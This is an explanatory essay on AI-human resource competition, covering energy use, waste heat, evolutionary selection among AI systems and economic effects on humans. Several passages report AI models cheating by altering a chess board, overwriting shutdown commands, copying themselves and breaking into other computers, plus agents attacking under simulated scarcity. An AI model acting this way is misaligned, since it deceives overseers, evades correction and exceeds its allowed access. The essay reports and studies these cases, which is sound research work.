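AI systems would need energy, materials and space for their equipment, as people do. In competition theory, people's chances of surviving alongside AI systems depend heavily on how much these needs overlap. AI systems wouldn't need food or breathable air, but they might still compete for farmland, depending on how much energy they sought and whether they could get it more easily elsewhere.

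### Why different goals might lead to the same needs

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, improve themselves and acquire resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argued that some instrumental goals help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

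*Institutional AI* (2026) gives the example of a system whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Pi has infinitely many digits, so the system could always use more computers, which need electricity and metals. A system whose goal was to cure diseases would also need computers, along with laboratories. Both systems would seek electricity from the same power stations, even though their goals are unrelated.

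The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The degree of pursuit matters too, since most people want some money but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would pursue power so far that humans permanently lost control of their future.

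The resource argument doesn't require AI systems to be willing to steal. Moravec's robot companies outbid people for land and energy, which they could do even if they objected to theft. To hold back, they would need a scruple about buying too much, which is rarer among people and companies. Thorstad's objection still has some force here, because a system that cared about human welfare would also care how its purchases affected people.

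In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. In their model an agent moves between states, each of which carries a reward. For example, an agent might have to choose between shutting down for good, which is a single state, and entering a room from which it can reach several others. Across all the ways of rearranging the rewards among the states, the highest reward lands on one of the room's states more often than on the shutdown state, so most of the resulting goals favour the room. They proved a general version of this result, but only conjectured that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

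Thorstad replies with a thought experiment that he calls Dreamland. He replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent does nothing but count sheep, and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting argument implies that most goals favour going there, so engineers could make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. If that seems absurd, it is because a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, so the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose. This is a strong objection to treating shuffled goals as equally likely. Developers don't pick a system's goals at random, although they don't fully control them either.

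In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. If he is right, the thesis is a better guide to a single dominant AI than to rival AI systems.

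Evidence from existing systems is mixed. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is good evidence that the model understands what people would object to, but weaker evidence of how it would act. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes experiments on behaviour. In one, models playing chess against a much stronger program occasionally cheated by altering the board, especially after being told that they couldn't win normally. In another, models working through maths problems sometimes overwrote a command to shut down, even when their instructions explicitly forbade it. In both cases the models removed an obstacle to their current task, but they didn't stockpile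 resources for later.

Whatever goals AI systems have, and even if they have none, they use electricity whenever people run them. Their demand for energy can therefore grow very large simply because people find them useful.

### How much energy AI uses now

Data centres, which house the computers behind AI and most other online services, used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (April 2026). That is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW). World consumption was 28,200 TWh, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*, so data centres used about 1.7 per cent of it. AI accounted for only part of the data centres' use, but that part is growing fast. Consumption rose by 17 per cent in all data centres and by 50 per cent in those that specialise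 in AI.

In April the IEA expected data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030. Its *World Energy Outlook 2026* raises the figure to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency tracks 93 purpose-built AI data centres, whose capacity increased tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026.

This growth happened even though the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA. People kept finding more tasks for AI, and some of the new ones, such as making videos, take hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. Greater efficiency also lets AI companies bid more for electricity, because they earn more from each unit.

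A share of 1.7 per cent worldwide can still mean a severe shortage in one place. Data centres account for almost half of the expected growth in American electricity demand to 2030, according to the IEA. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, though the agency doesn't expect developers to build them all. WAM's *IEA: Global electricity demand to surge by 2030* (2026) reports that projects totalling more than 2,500 GW were waiting for a grid connection. The queue includes solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so new supply is delayed along with new demand. Some American developers plan to burn gas on site rather than wait.

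Residents in many places oppose new data centres, partly because they fear higher bills. The IEA thinks prices could rise or fall. Where power is already scarce, a large new customer can make new plants and lines necessary, and the expense raises prices. Where there is spare capacity, a new customer helps pay for equipment that would otherwise sit idle, and prices may fall. Regulators also decide who pays for the upgrades.

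All the bidders in these disputes are companies. Five technology firms now invest more each year than the whole world invests in producing oil and gas, and they do so because their managers and shareholders expect a profit. No AI system is buying electricity on its own account. The IEA notes that construction now depends on outside investors, so it could slow down if they lost confidence. The scramble therefore shows that computing can compete with other uses of electricity, but it is no evidence about what AI systems would buy if they had money of their own. (To a household with a higher bill, of course, it makes no difference who the other bidder was.)

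### What people use and what the Sun supplies

Over the longer term, physics limits how much energy there is to compete for. The table compares the main energy flows in terawatts (TW). One terawatt is a trillion watts, or a thousand gigawatts.

| Flow of energy | Average power (TW) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in 2025 | 0.055 | 485 TWh a year |
| Human bodies | 0.8 | 100 watts each for about 8.2 billion people |
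| All human energy use | 20 | About 180,000 TWh a year |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 173,000 | 1,360 watts per square metre across Earth's disc |
| The Sun's whole output | 380 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts |

Earth gets so little of the Sun's output because it is small and far away. By the time sunlight has travelled 150 million kilometres it has spread over an enormous sphere, and Earth's disc covers about 4.5 parts in ten billion of it. (Whether an AI system would leave people even that much is a separate question.)

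The 0.8 TW that human bodies use greatly understates what people need, because crops are very poor at turning sunlight into food. Farms and pastures cover about 48 million square kilometres. If they receive an average of 180 watts per square metre, about 8,600 TW of sunlight falls on them, roughly ten thousand times the power of all the human bodies they feed. The human reserve is therefore better measured in land than in watts.

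Solar farms make much better use of land. They typically yield about 10 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night and including the gaps between panels. At that rate, today's data centres could run on about 5,500 square kilometres, roughly twice the size of Luxembourg. If they used a hundred times as much energy, they would need an area about the size of France, which the world's deserts could easily provide. Ten thousand times as much would take more land than all the world's farms and pastures. So AI systems could grow a great deal without taking farmland, but not indefinitely.

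### Harm without taking any land

AI systems could also harm people by heating the planet. Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, calculate that present human energy use adds about 0.04 watts per square metre, averaged over Earth's surface. The greenhouse gases that people have released add 2.7, so today's waste heat causes little warming by comparison. But if energy use rose to 25 times its present level, or about 500 TW, waste heat would add 1 watt per square metre.

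Balbi and Lingam estimate the warming by balancing the energy that Earth takes in against the energy it radiates away:

Warming = T × [(1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^¼ − 1]

Here T is Earth's present average temperature, 288 kelvin (15 degrees Celsius), and Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre. A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3, and S is the strength of sunlight in space, 1,360 watts per square metre. When Q is 1 watt per square metre, the formula gives about 0.3 degrees of warming.

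That estimate is probably too low. For 1.2 watts per square metre, Balbi and Lingam got 0.36 degrees of warming from the formula, while detailed climate simulations for the United States and western Europe had given 0.44 to 0.54. The formula also leaves out feedbacks, such as melting ice that exposes darker ground. Climate scientists usually estimate 3 degrees of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide, which implies about 0.8 degrees in the long run for each extra watt per square metre.

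At 500 times today's energy use, the formula gives about 6 degrees of warming. Balbi and Lingam cite research in which rapid warming of that size could cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. With feedbacks, only about 200 times today's use might be enough.

How soon this could happen depends on the rate of growth. If total human energy use kept rising by 2 per cent a year, it would take about 160 years to reach 500 TW, 25 times its present level. Data centres alone, starting from 55 GW, would need just over 13 doublings to reach that level. That would take about 65 years at the pace the IEA expects for this decade, if such growth could last that long. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a tentative research note, estimates that once robots could build more robots without human labour, their numbers might at first double in about a year, and then faster as the technology improved.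 Thirteen doublings would then take 13 years or less.

The amount of heat added also depends on the energy source. Nuclear reactors and fossil fuels release heat from energy that would otherwise have stayed stored. Solar panels use light that was arriving anyway, so they warm the planet only by absorbing some light that the ground would have reflected. For a perfect panel, the extra heat is at most 30 per cent of the power it supplies. Real panels add more heat for the same power, because they turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity. A panel that reflects 10 per cent of the light, on pale ground that used to reflect 30 per cent, adds about as much heat as it produces electricity. Over dark forest it would add much less.

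Forethought suggests that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching Earth could run a hundred trillion robots, each using as much power as a human body, or about 10,000 TW in total. Depending on the solar panels, using this power would add between 6 and 20 watts of heat per square metre, two to seven times the effect of greenhouse gases so far. That much heat would seriously endanger the people living on the other 95 per cent of the sunlight.

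As in Gause's tubes, the outcome could depend partly on which side better tolerates waste, such as heat. Computers work better when cool, so AI systems would have some reason to stop the planet from overheating, perhaps by shading it. But electronics can tolerate temperatures that would kill people and crops, so AI systems might not act until long after people needed them to.

### Would AI systems move to space?

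Some optimists expect this competition to end when AI systems leave Earth. In *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, Ugo Bardi says that the best sites on Earth get about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre after all losses, while a panel in space gets 1,360 around the clock. He therefore expects AI systems to settle mainly in orbit and to get many of their minerals from the Moon, Mars and asteroids.

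On Earth, Bardi expects a boundary between AI systems and humans like the treeline on a mountain. Trees usually beat grass by shading it, but above a certain height they can't grow and only grass remains. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people have ever lived, and badly in rainforests, cloudy coasts and the far north. Bardi estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the ice-free land is poor for panels but decent for people. AI systems short of minerals wouldn't waste panels on that land.

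Bardi's treeline is less secure than a real one, because AI systems could put wind turbines or nuclear reactors where sunlight is weak, while a tree can't redesign itself to live higher up. Weak sunlight is also still useful. A solar panel in northern Germany produces roughly half as much electricity as one in the Sahara, and Germans have installed millions of panels. Even the future Bardi describes would be a marginal habitat for many people. He leaves them the temperate and polar regions, although around 40 per cent of people now live in the tropics, and he expects a smaller population living with simpler technology because the best ores would be gone.

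The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had answered the general argument in 2023. He agrees that space holds far more energy than Earth does, but argues that a system indifferent to people can take both, and will take what is on Earth as long as that is worth more than the resources needed to collect it. Earth is also the nearest source of material, since the machines would start there.

One of Soares's examples is that AI systems could burn living things for fuel. The gain would be small. All life on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning it would release about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in a day and a half. But any gain would be enough for his argument, because an indifferent system would place no value on what it burned.

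Soares also points out that AI systems could freeze Earth without touching it, by surrounding the Sun with collectors that capture all its light. Earth absorbs about 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, while heat from its interior supplies less than a tenth of a watt. Bardi's move to space would therefore protect people only if the collectors let Earth's share of the light through. The ring of satellites he has in mind, which would circle Earth, would block little of it.

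Gravity supports Bardi on materials, since getting a kilogram away from Earth takes about 22 times as much energy as getting it away from the Moon. Once space had mines and factories, builders there would have little reason to bring rock up from Earth. Until then, nearly everything they used would have to come from Earth.

### Before space industry is cheap

A data centre in orbit can lose heat only by radiating it, because there is no air or water to carry it away. A one-gigawatt data centre would need about 4 square kilometres of solar panels and another square kilometre or so of radiators at around room temperature. It would also need shielding and spare parts, and rockets would have to carry all of it up. For now, building a data centre in Texas is much cheaper, even with a long wait for a grid connection.

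Fast growth in data centres could use up a lot of land. If their energy use doubled every year for ten years, it would reach about 57 TW. Supplying that from solar farms would take 5.7 million square kilometres, about an eighth of the area of all farms and pastures. At the growth rate the International Energy Agency projects, energy use would only quadruple in that time, and the solar farms would take about 22,000 square kilometres, roughly a sixth of the area of England.

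Shortages of memory chips, electrical transformers and gas turbines, along with slow planning decisions, are holding back AI's growth for now. Automated factories could relieve the shortages, but they would also speed up rocket production. The outcome for people depends on whether expanding into space becomes cheaper than expanding on Earth before machines have spread over much of the land.

While governments still control the land, they could influence whether industry moves to orbit. A charge on land or waste heat would make orbit more attractive, and heat from a data centre in space hardly warms Earth. Moravec imagined taxes having the same effect. Without such a charge, people might not get back the land they had already lost, even if space industry became cheap. The owner of a working solar farm has little reason to tear it down just because a newer one in orbit produces more.

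## Would competition among AI systems favour those that spare nothing for humans?

Competition would favour AI systems that spare nothing for humans if sparing something kept slowing a system's growth and nobody compensated it for the loss. A system that gives away a share of everything it produces falls further behind its rivals every year, while one that gives away a fixed amount falls slightly behind early on and then grows about as fast as they do. For now, people decide which AI systems get copied, and researchers disagree about how long that will last and how much protection it offers.

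### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions under which natural selection occurs in any population, with or without genes. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI development meets all three.

- Variation: individuals differ. Companies, armies and private users want different things from AI, so there will be many systems with different goals and abilities.
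- Retention: each generation resembles the one before. Developers modify existing systems or reuse their designs and training data, and systems can also imitate each other.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others. Users adopt the systems that work best and drop the rest.

Meeting these conditions doesn't by itself make AI systems selfish. That depends on which traits spread. By "selfish" Hendrycks means behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose one company tells its AI system never to break the law, while a competitor tells its system only to avoid getting caught. The competitor's system has more options, so it will sometimes make money where the other can't, and other companies will be tempted to copy it. A rule against taking land that humans live on would also limit a system's options.

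Hendrycks then goes through the mechanisms that lead animals and people to help each other, and finds that most would leave humans out. AI systems would return favours only while humans had something to offer, and he notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens. A gene for helping relatives spreads if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by how closely related the two are, exceeds what the helper loses. The relatedness between an AI system and a human is practically zero. Cooperative groups often beat uncooperative ones, but a group of AI systems would gain nothing by including humans who added nothing to it. Hendrycks doesn't count on moral insight to protect humans either, because a system that wanted as much happiness as possible might replace people with digital minds that needed less space and energy.

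He calls the end of this process fitness convergence. If AI systems could edit their own goals, those that valued anything besides their own spread would spend resources on it and lose to those that didn't. Hinton's example of two systems, one slightly more self-interested than the other, describes the first few steps of this process.

### Who does the selecting?

In *The selfish machine*, published in *Philosophical Studies*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have made many dogs gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or not letting them breed. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if humans control their reproduction, and by that test today's AI systems are domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop and release.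 Animals that regain control of their own breeding go feral, and natural selection resumes.

Boudry and Friederich use the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. It is most Darwinian when offspring inherit from only a few parents, differ from them slightly, and survive or die without anybody choosing. AI companies, by contrast, borrow ideas from each other's products, redesign systems in large leaps, and choose what to keep.

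They argue that a competitive market needn't change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Hendrycks draws the opposite conclusion from AI's history. Developers moved from chess programs whose rules people could read to networks that teach themselves and acquire abilities nobody planned, because the networks worked better.

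The comparison with airlines is weaker for resources. Passengers on a dangerous airline risk their own lives, so they have a reason to pay for safety. A company that uses AI to run a solar farm profits from the land, while the people who lived there bear the loss. Its customers have little reason to choose a system that takes less, unless the law gives them one.

A domesticated species can still displace others. Cattle are docile and people control their breeding, but ranching has still taken grassland from wild animals worldwide. AI systems that always obeyed their owners could displace other people in the same way. Boudry and Friederich themselves warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, since an army could select its AI systems to be lethal.

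They also argue that AI systems that escaped human control might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. A single dominant AI could do that, but rival AI systems would find it harder, because each could plan its own successors and still lose to a rival whose successors grew faster. To stop the competition, the rivals would have to agree to limits and enforce them.

### The exchange in PNAS

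In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Evolvable AI*, a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. They expect cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystem scenarios, because these have evolved even in very simple digital systems.

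*AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, argues that an efficiently self-replicating AI system would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive, because AI systems and people draw on the same resources. The system wouldn't have to be very intelligent to do this, just as the rabies virus manipulates the mammals it infects without any intelligence.

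Müller and his co-authors don't think breeding AI systems is safe either. Imperfect control favours systems that escape it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Farmers mostly bred animals for traits that didn't make them harder to control, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive its developers.

Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be very dangerous, but called their view of how close it was "overstated". He had noted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* that their distinction between breeders and ecosystems closely resembles his own between domestication and blind evolution. They therefore disagree mostly about how easily AI could pass from one to the other.

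Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that it could happen soon. Developers can judge a very complex system only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and have broken into other computers to do so. One study they cite, by Xudong Pan and colleagues (2025), reported that 11 of 32 systems tested could make a working copy of themselves. Müller and his co-authors think governments should act before the danger is certain, because human society may be at stake.

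Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that for thousands of years dog breeders also judged only by what they could see. He adds that a language model gains nothing by deceiving people, because the deception's success doesn't affect whether the model is copied in future. That second claim is too strong. Developers keep and build on the models that users like, so a model that misleads users into overrating it may well have more successors that behave the same way.

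One of Boudry's readers thought that a break-in in July 2026 had already refuted him. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that the agents had mainly been trying to work out how the test was scoring them. Agents pursuing a score their developers set are not feral, but the break-in supports Müller and colleagues' other claim, that breeding can go wrong even while people still do the selecting.

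Copying is also only one part of evolution. Selection cannot favour some copies over others if they are all identical, and each copy needs expensive chips and electricity, whose loss may be noticed by whoever pays for them. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, finds that domestication can leave organisms poorly suited to life in the wild, but that many return to it anyway. An AI system could more easily survive without human support if it could earn money, since it could then rent the computers it ran on.

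A competitor can survive without the species it displaces, as *P. aurelia* did in Gause's tubes. Boudry finds some comfort in the fact that parasites almost never kill off their host populations, but that would be reassuring only if AI systems kept needing humans as parasites need hosts.

Humans and AI might also become so interdependent that they evolve as a unit. Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* reports on a 2025 PNAS paper that considers this possibility, in which humans could become components of a larger entity that AI coordinates. Competition would then preserve people to the extent that units with people did better than units without them. Hendrycks doubts that units with people would do better for long.

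### What sparing humans costs a growing economy

Suppose that two AI economies start at the same size, and that each would double every year if it put all its output back into growth. If one gives humans 1 per cent of its output every year and the other gives nothing, the first grows by 99 per cent a year instead of 100. After a century it is 61 per cent of its rival's size (0.995¹⁰⁰). If it gives 10 per cent, it ends up at less than 1 per cent of its rival's size (0.95¹⁰⁰).

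Now suppose the system gives humans a fixed 10 units a year instead. After one year it has 1,990 units and its rival has 2,000. After two years it has 3,970 and its rival has 4,000. The gap levels off at about 1 per cent of the rival's size, because 10 units soon become a negligible share of the system's resources.

| What the AI economy gives humans | Size after 10 years, compared with its rival | After 50 years | After 100 years |
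|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of output | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 10 per cent of output | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 10 units every year | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 10 units at first, doubling every year | 95% | 75% | 50% |

Giving humans a fixed amount has the same effect on an AI system as starting about five days late. A proportional gift lowers the system's growth rate, a disadvantage that selection acts on for as long as growth continues.

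With a fixed payment, the lasting loss is:

Loss = yearly payment / (starting size × growth rate)

At a growth rate of 100 per cent, using 10 units a year to support humans would reduce the economy's eventual size by 1 per cent. At 3 per cent, it would reduce it by a third. Explosive growth in AI economies is alarming in other ways, but it would make the reduction from supporting a fixed number of people smaller, provided that the resources needed to support them stayed fixed.

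The cost of leaving resources to humans might grow as fast as the economy, as in the last row of the table. Even if humans kept the same farmland and their number stayed the same, the opportunity cost of leaving them that land would rise if AI systems could earn more from it every year, just as rents rise in a growing city. The cost would also rise if the human population grew or if people expected to share in the new wealth.

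Energy use can't double every year for a century within the solar system, because starting from what data centres use today, it would reach the Sun's whole output after about 53 years. Growth might therefore end while an economy that gave away 1 per cent was still about three quarters the size of a rival that gave away nothing. It would be smaller, but it would not have been eliminated. Britain, for example, kept its lead throughout its costly campaign against the slave trade. The smaller economy would disappear only if its rival could take what it owned or drain a common pool on which both depended.

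Selection can also be offset. Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. It divides the change in a trait's average into two parts:

Change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the share of an economy's output that goes to humans, w is the factor by which the economy grows in a year, and w̄ is the average of w. Cov, the covariance, is negative when economies with a higher z grow more slowly. E means the average across economies, and Δz is any change in an economy's z, for example because its owners or a government change its rules.

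If two AI economies start at the same size, and one gives humans nothing while the other gives 10 per cent, the average gift is 5 per cent. If they then grow by factors of 2 and 1.9 in a year, the first part of the equation lowers the average, weighted by size, to 4.87 per cent. A government could cancel this fall by raising each economy's gift by 0.13 percentage points. Moravec's tax would go further by removing the difference in growth. Both remedies assume that the government can still make AI economies obey.

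### Expanding first and giving later

Hendrycks's fitness convergence depends on the assumption that a system which values something besides its own spread will spend resources on it straight away. But the researcher Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that space colonists who wanted to fill the universe with happy beings could put nearly everything into expansion at first and create the happy beings afterwards. They would spread almost as fast as colonists who cared only about spreading. Paul Christiano, who later led research on AI alignment at OpenAI, similarly argued in 2013 that an altruist who cares about the distant future has the same reason as anyone else to gather resources now, so competition may favour patience more than selfishness.

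In the example above, the economy can give away far more if it reinvests first. If it gives away 1 per cent of its output in the first year, it gives 10 units. If it reinvests everything for ten years and then gives away 1 per cent of a year's output, it gives 10,240.

People can wait for luxuries, but they die within a couple of months without food, so the human reserve is the part of a generous system's plans that it can't postpone. The reserve also takes up the largest share of the system's resources at the beginning. Half of the lasting loss from setting aside 10 units a year comes from the first year, and seven eighths comes from the first three. A system under pressure from rivals would therefore gain most by cutting the reserve in the early years, when it and its rivals were still mostly on Earth and competing with people for land. It might keep frozen embryos and bring humanity back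 later, but that wouldn't save the people alive when the food ran out.

A generous system could avoid this by maintaining the reserve from the start and postponing everything else. If the reserve really does require a fixed amount of resources, the system can maintain it without falling much behind.

A system that plans to be generous later could keep putting this off, because while rivals remain it always has a reason to expand a little more first. Its goals may change in the meantime, especially if it makes many copies and edits some of them. People watching it could not tell from its behaviour whether it would ever be generous, because both kinds of system would be gathering everything they could.

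### How language models behave when resources run short

Researchers have begun to test what AI agents do with scarce resources, though only in simulations. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) describes the best known of these, GovSim, which has three settings: a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they catch as much as they like and discuss it afterwards, and then the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills completely and they can fish indefinitely. If each takes 12, they empty the lake in the third month.

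A group survived if its resource lasted twelve months. Most of the language models failed to make the resource last that long, and even the best had a survival rate below 54 per cent. When a greedy newcomer joined an established group, inequality increased and cooperation sometimes collapsed.

Poor foresight seems to explain much of the failure. Agents did better when the researchers reminded them what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), large models cooperated with or without the reminder, while small ones needed it. In mixed groups, stronger models could lead weaker ones to take sustainable amounts. But better reasoning doesn't always help. When David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had models contribute to a common fund in 2025, some models built to reason step by step, such as OpenAI's o1, contributed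 less than ordinary ones.

In 2025, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami ran a harsher test. They adapted Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Their language-model agents used up energy and died when it ran out. The agents could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other, and nobody told them to try to survive. When food was plentiful, they shared and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, the attack rate exceeded 80 per cent in the strongest models. In another test, the researchers told agents to fetch treasure. All of them did so when the path was safe, but only 33 per cent did when it led through deadly poison.

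Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes added selection in a study published in December 2024. Twelve agents took turns giving some of their resources to another agent, who received double the amount. The giver could see how generous the recipient had been in the past. The richer half survived each generation, and new agents saw the survivors' strategies before drawing up their own. Over ten generations, groups running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous, while groups running OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. So selection doesn't always favour selfish agents, at least where agents with a reputation for generosity receive more.

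The models in these studies are all well behind today's, and the scarcity existed only in text, so no model lost computing power when an agent "starved". Language models have also been trained on many stories about famine and games about survival, so an agent that attacks may be continuing a familiar plot. Most importantly, the agents were equals. None of the simulations included a large group of dependants who could neither repay a gift nor punish an attack, which is the position Hendrycks describes for humans. The simulations also didn't run for long enough, or with enough real growth, to show whether sparing such a group would put an agent at a serious disadvantage.

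### Keeping control of replication

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry want to stop AI from reaching the ecosystem scenario. They propose controls that prevent any system from copying itself without permission. They would also treat variants of a model as genetic material and change the selection pressures so that deception gives no advantage. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete". Boudry disagrees with them about much else but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and expects people to need domesticated AI systems to hunt down any feral ones.

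Complete control would be hard to achieve, and it may not be necessary. Some rats get into Alberta, but the province catches them before they can establish themselves. Suppose that each escaped copy of an AI system makes half a copy on average before somebody deletes it. A single escape then leads to two copies in total, counting the first, and the line dies out. If each makes 0.9 copies, the total is ten. If each makes more than one, the line can grow without limit. The danger that Müller and colleagues describe remains, because every additional copy is another chance for a variant that is harder to catch. How quickly copies are deleted would therefore matter as much as the number of escapes.

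Before governments can control replication, they need to know which systems could evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, propose that regulators check for five properties:

- The system can create new copies or instances by itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions.
- It can vary them, for example by rewriting or merging them.
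- Rewards, sales, survival or success at evading controls affect which variants last.
- It has access to the outside world through web browsers, cloud computing or robots.

Some systems already have several of these properties. In their letter, Rana and Singh cite an agent that can rewrite its own prompt, skills and memory during a continuous run. They would require developers to record each system's ancestry and be able to revoke any variant. They would also bar systems from obtaining cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. They call for measurable thresholds but don't specify how much of each property would be too much.

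Rules like these have the same weakness as Moravec's tax. A country that required human approval for every copy might see its AI economy grow more slowly than one that let systems copy themselves, so each government would want the others to adopt the rules first. Control over replication also only determines who selects the AI systems. A company or government with complete control could still choose the systems that made the most money from land, even if people were living on it.

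## Could humans still afford food, land and energy?

If AI systems could do all human work and needed the same land and energy as people, wages alone probably wouldn't be enough to live on in the long run. People who owned enough assets could keep buying what they needed for much longer. This assumes that courts enforce contracts and that AI systems, or the companies running them, get resources only by paying for them. Under those assumptions, the danger is the one Moravec described, that people couldn't afford what they need to live.

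People have starved before because they couldn't afford food. In 1981 the economist Amartya Sen argued that the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed two to three million people, had less to do with a shortage of rice than with its price. Wartime spending let buyers in Calcutta pay more for rice, while the wages of farm labourers lagged far behind. Historians still dispute how much rice there was, but many of the dead were landless people who had to buy their food.

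### Gains from trade, but at what wage?

Economists often reply that people would always have something to sell, because of comparative advantage. A party has a comparative advantage in a job if it gives up less than others do by doing that job. Suppose that in one day an AI system with robots can repair 100 roofs or write 1,000 programs, while a person can repair 5 roofs or write 1 program. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up ten programs for every roof it repairs, while the person gives up only a fifth of a program. If the person repairs five roofs in exchange for four programs each, they end the day with 20 programs instead of 1. The AI system's owner gives up 20 programs for the repairs, instead of the 50 the system could have written in the time it would have spent on them.

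The AI system's owner would never pay more than ten programs per roof, so a person who repairs five roofs a day can't earn more than 50 programs. If better robots let the AI system repair 1,000 roofs a day, it could repair a roof in the time it takes to write one program, and the most the person can earn falls to 5. The person still has a comparative advantage in roofs and gains from trade, but 5 programs may not buy enough food. As *Why I'm worried about job loss* points out, people can keep a comparative advantage while wages collapse and most of the gains go to owners of capital.

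Trade leaves people no worse off than they would be working alone, but they can survive by working alone only if they already have land, water and tools. A farmer who has these could refuse every offer and go on growing food. A tenant has to pay rent before growing anything, and the rent depends on what others would pay for the same field.

### Would a shortage of computing power protect wages?

The best-known case for optimism is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024). He accepts that AI may become better than people at everything. In his example, some computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. The human should still see the patient, because using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

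This works because computing power limits AI but not people. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* similarly describes people as limited by time and AI by computing power. Energy is different because both need it. Smith warned that if companies could make more computing power simply by using more energy, "it could make economic sense to starve human beings". He thought governments would probably prevent this, and that chip factories limited computing power more than energy did, since the cost of building one doubles about every four years.

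Steve Newman replied in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that break down with strong AI. One of these is probably that the supply of competitors is fixed. An executive who types faster than his secretary still hires the secretary because there is only one of him, but companies can keep making chips. Smith answered that a society with more AI is richer and wants more things done, so the value of AI's best uses keeps rising, and the tasks where AI is least valuable stay open to humans.

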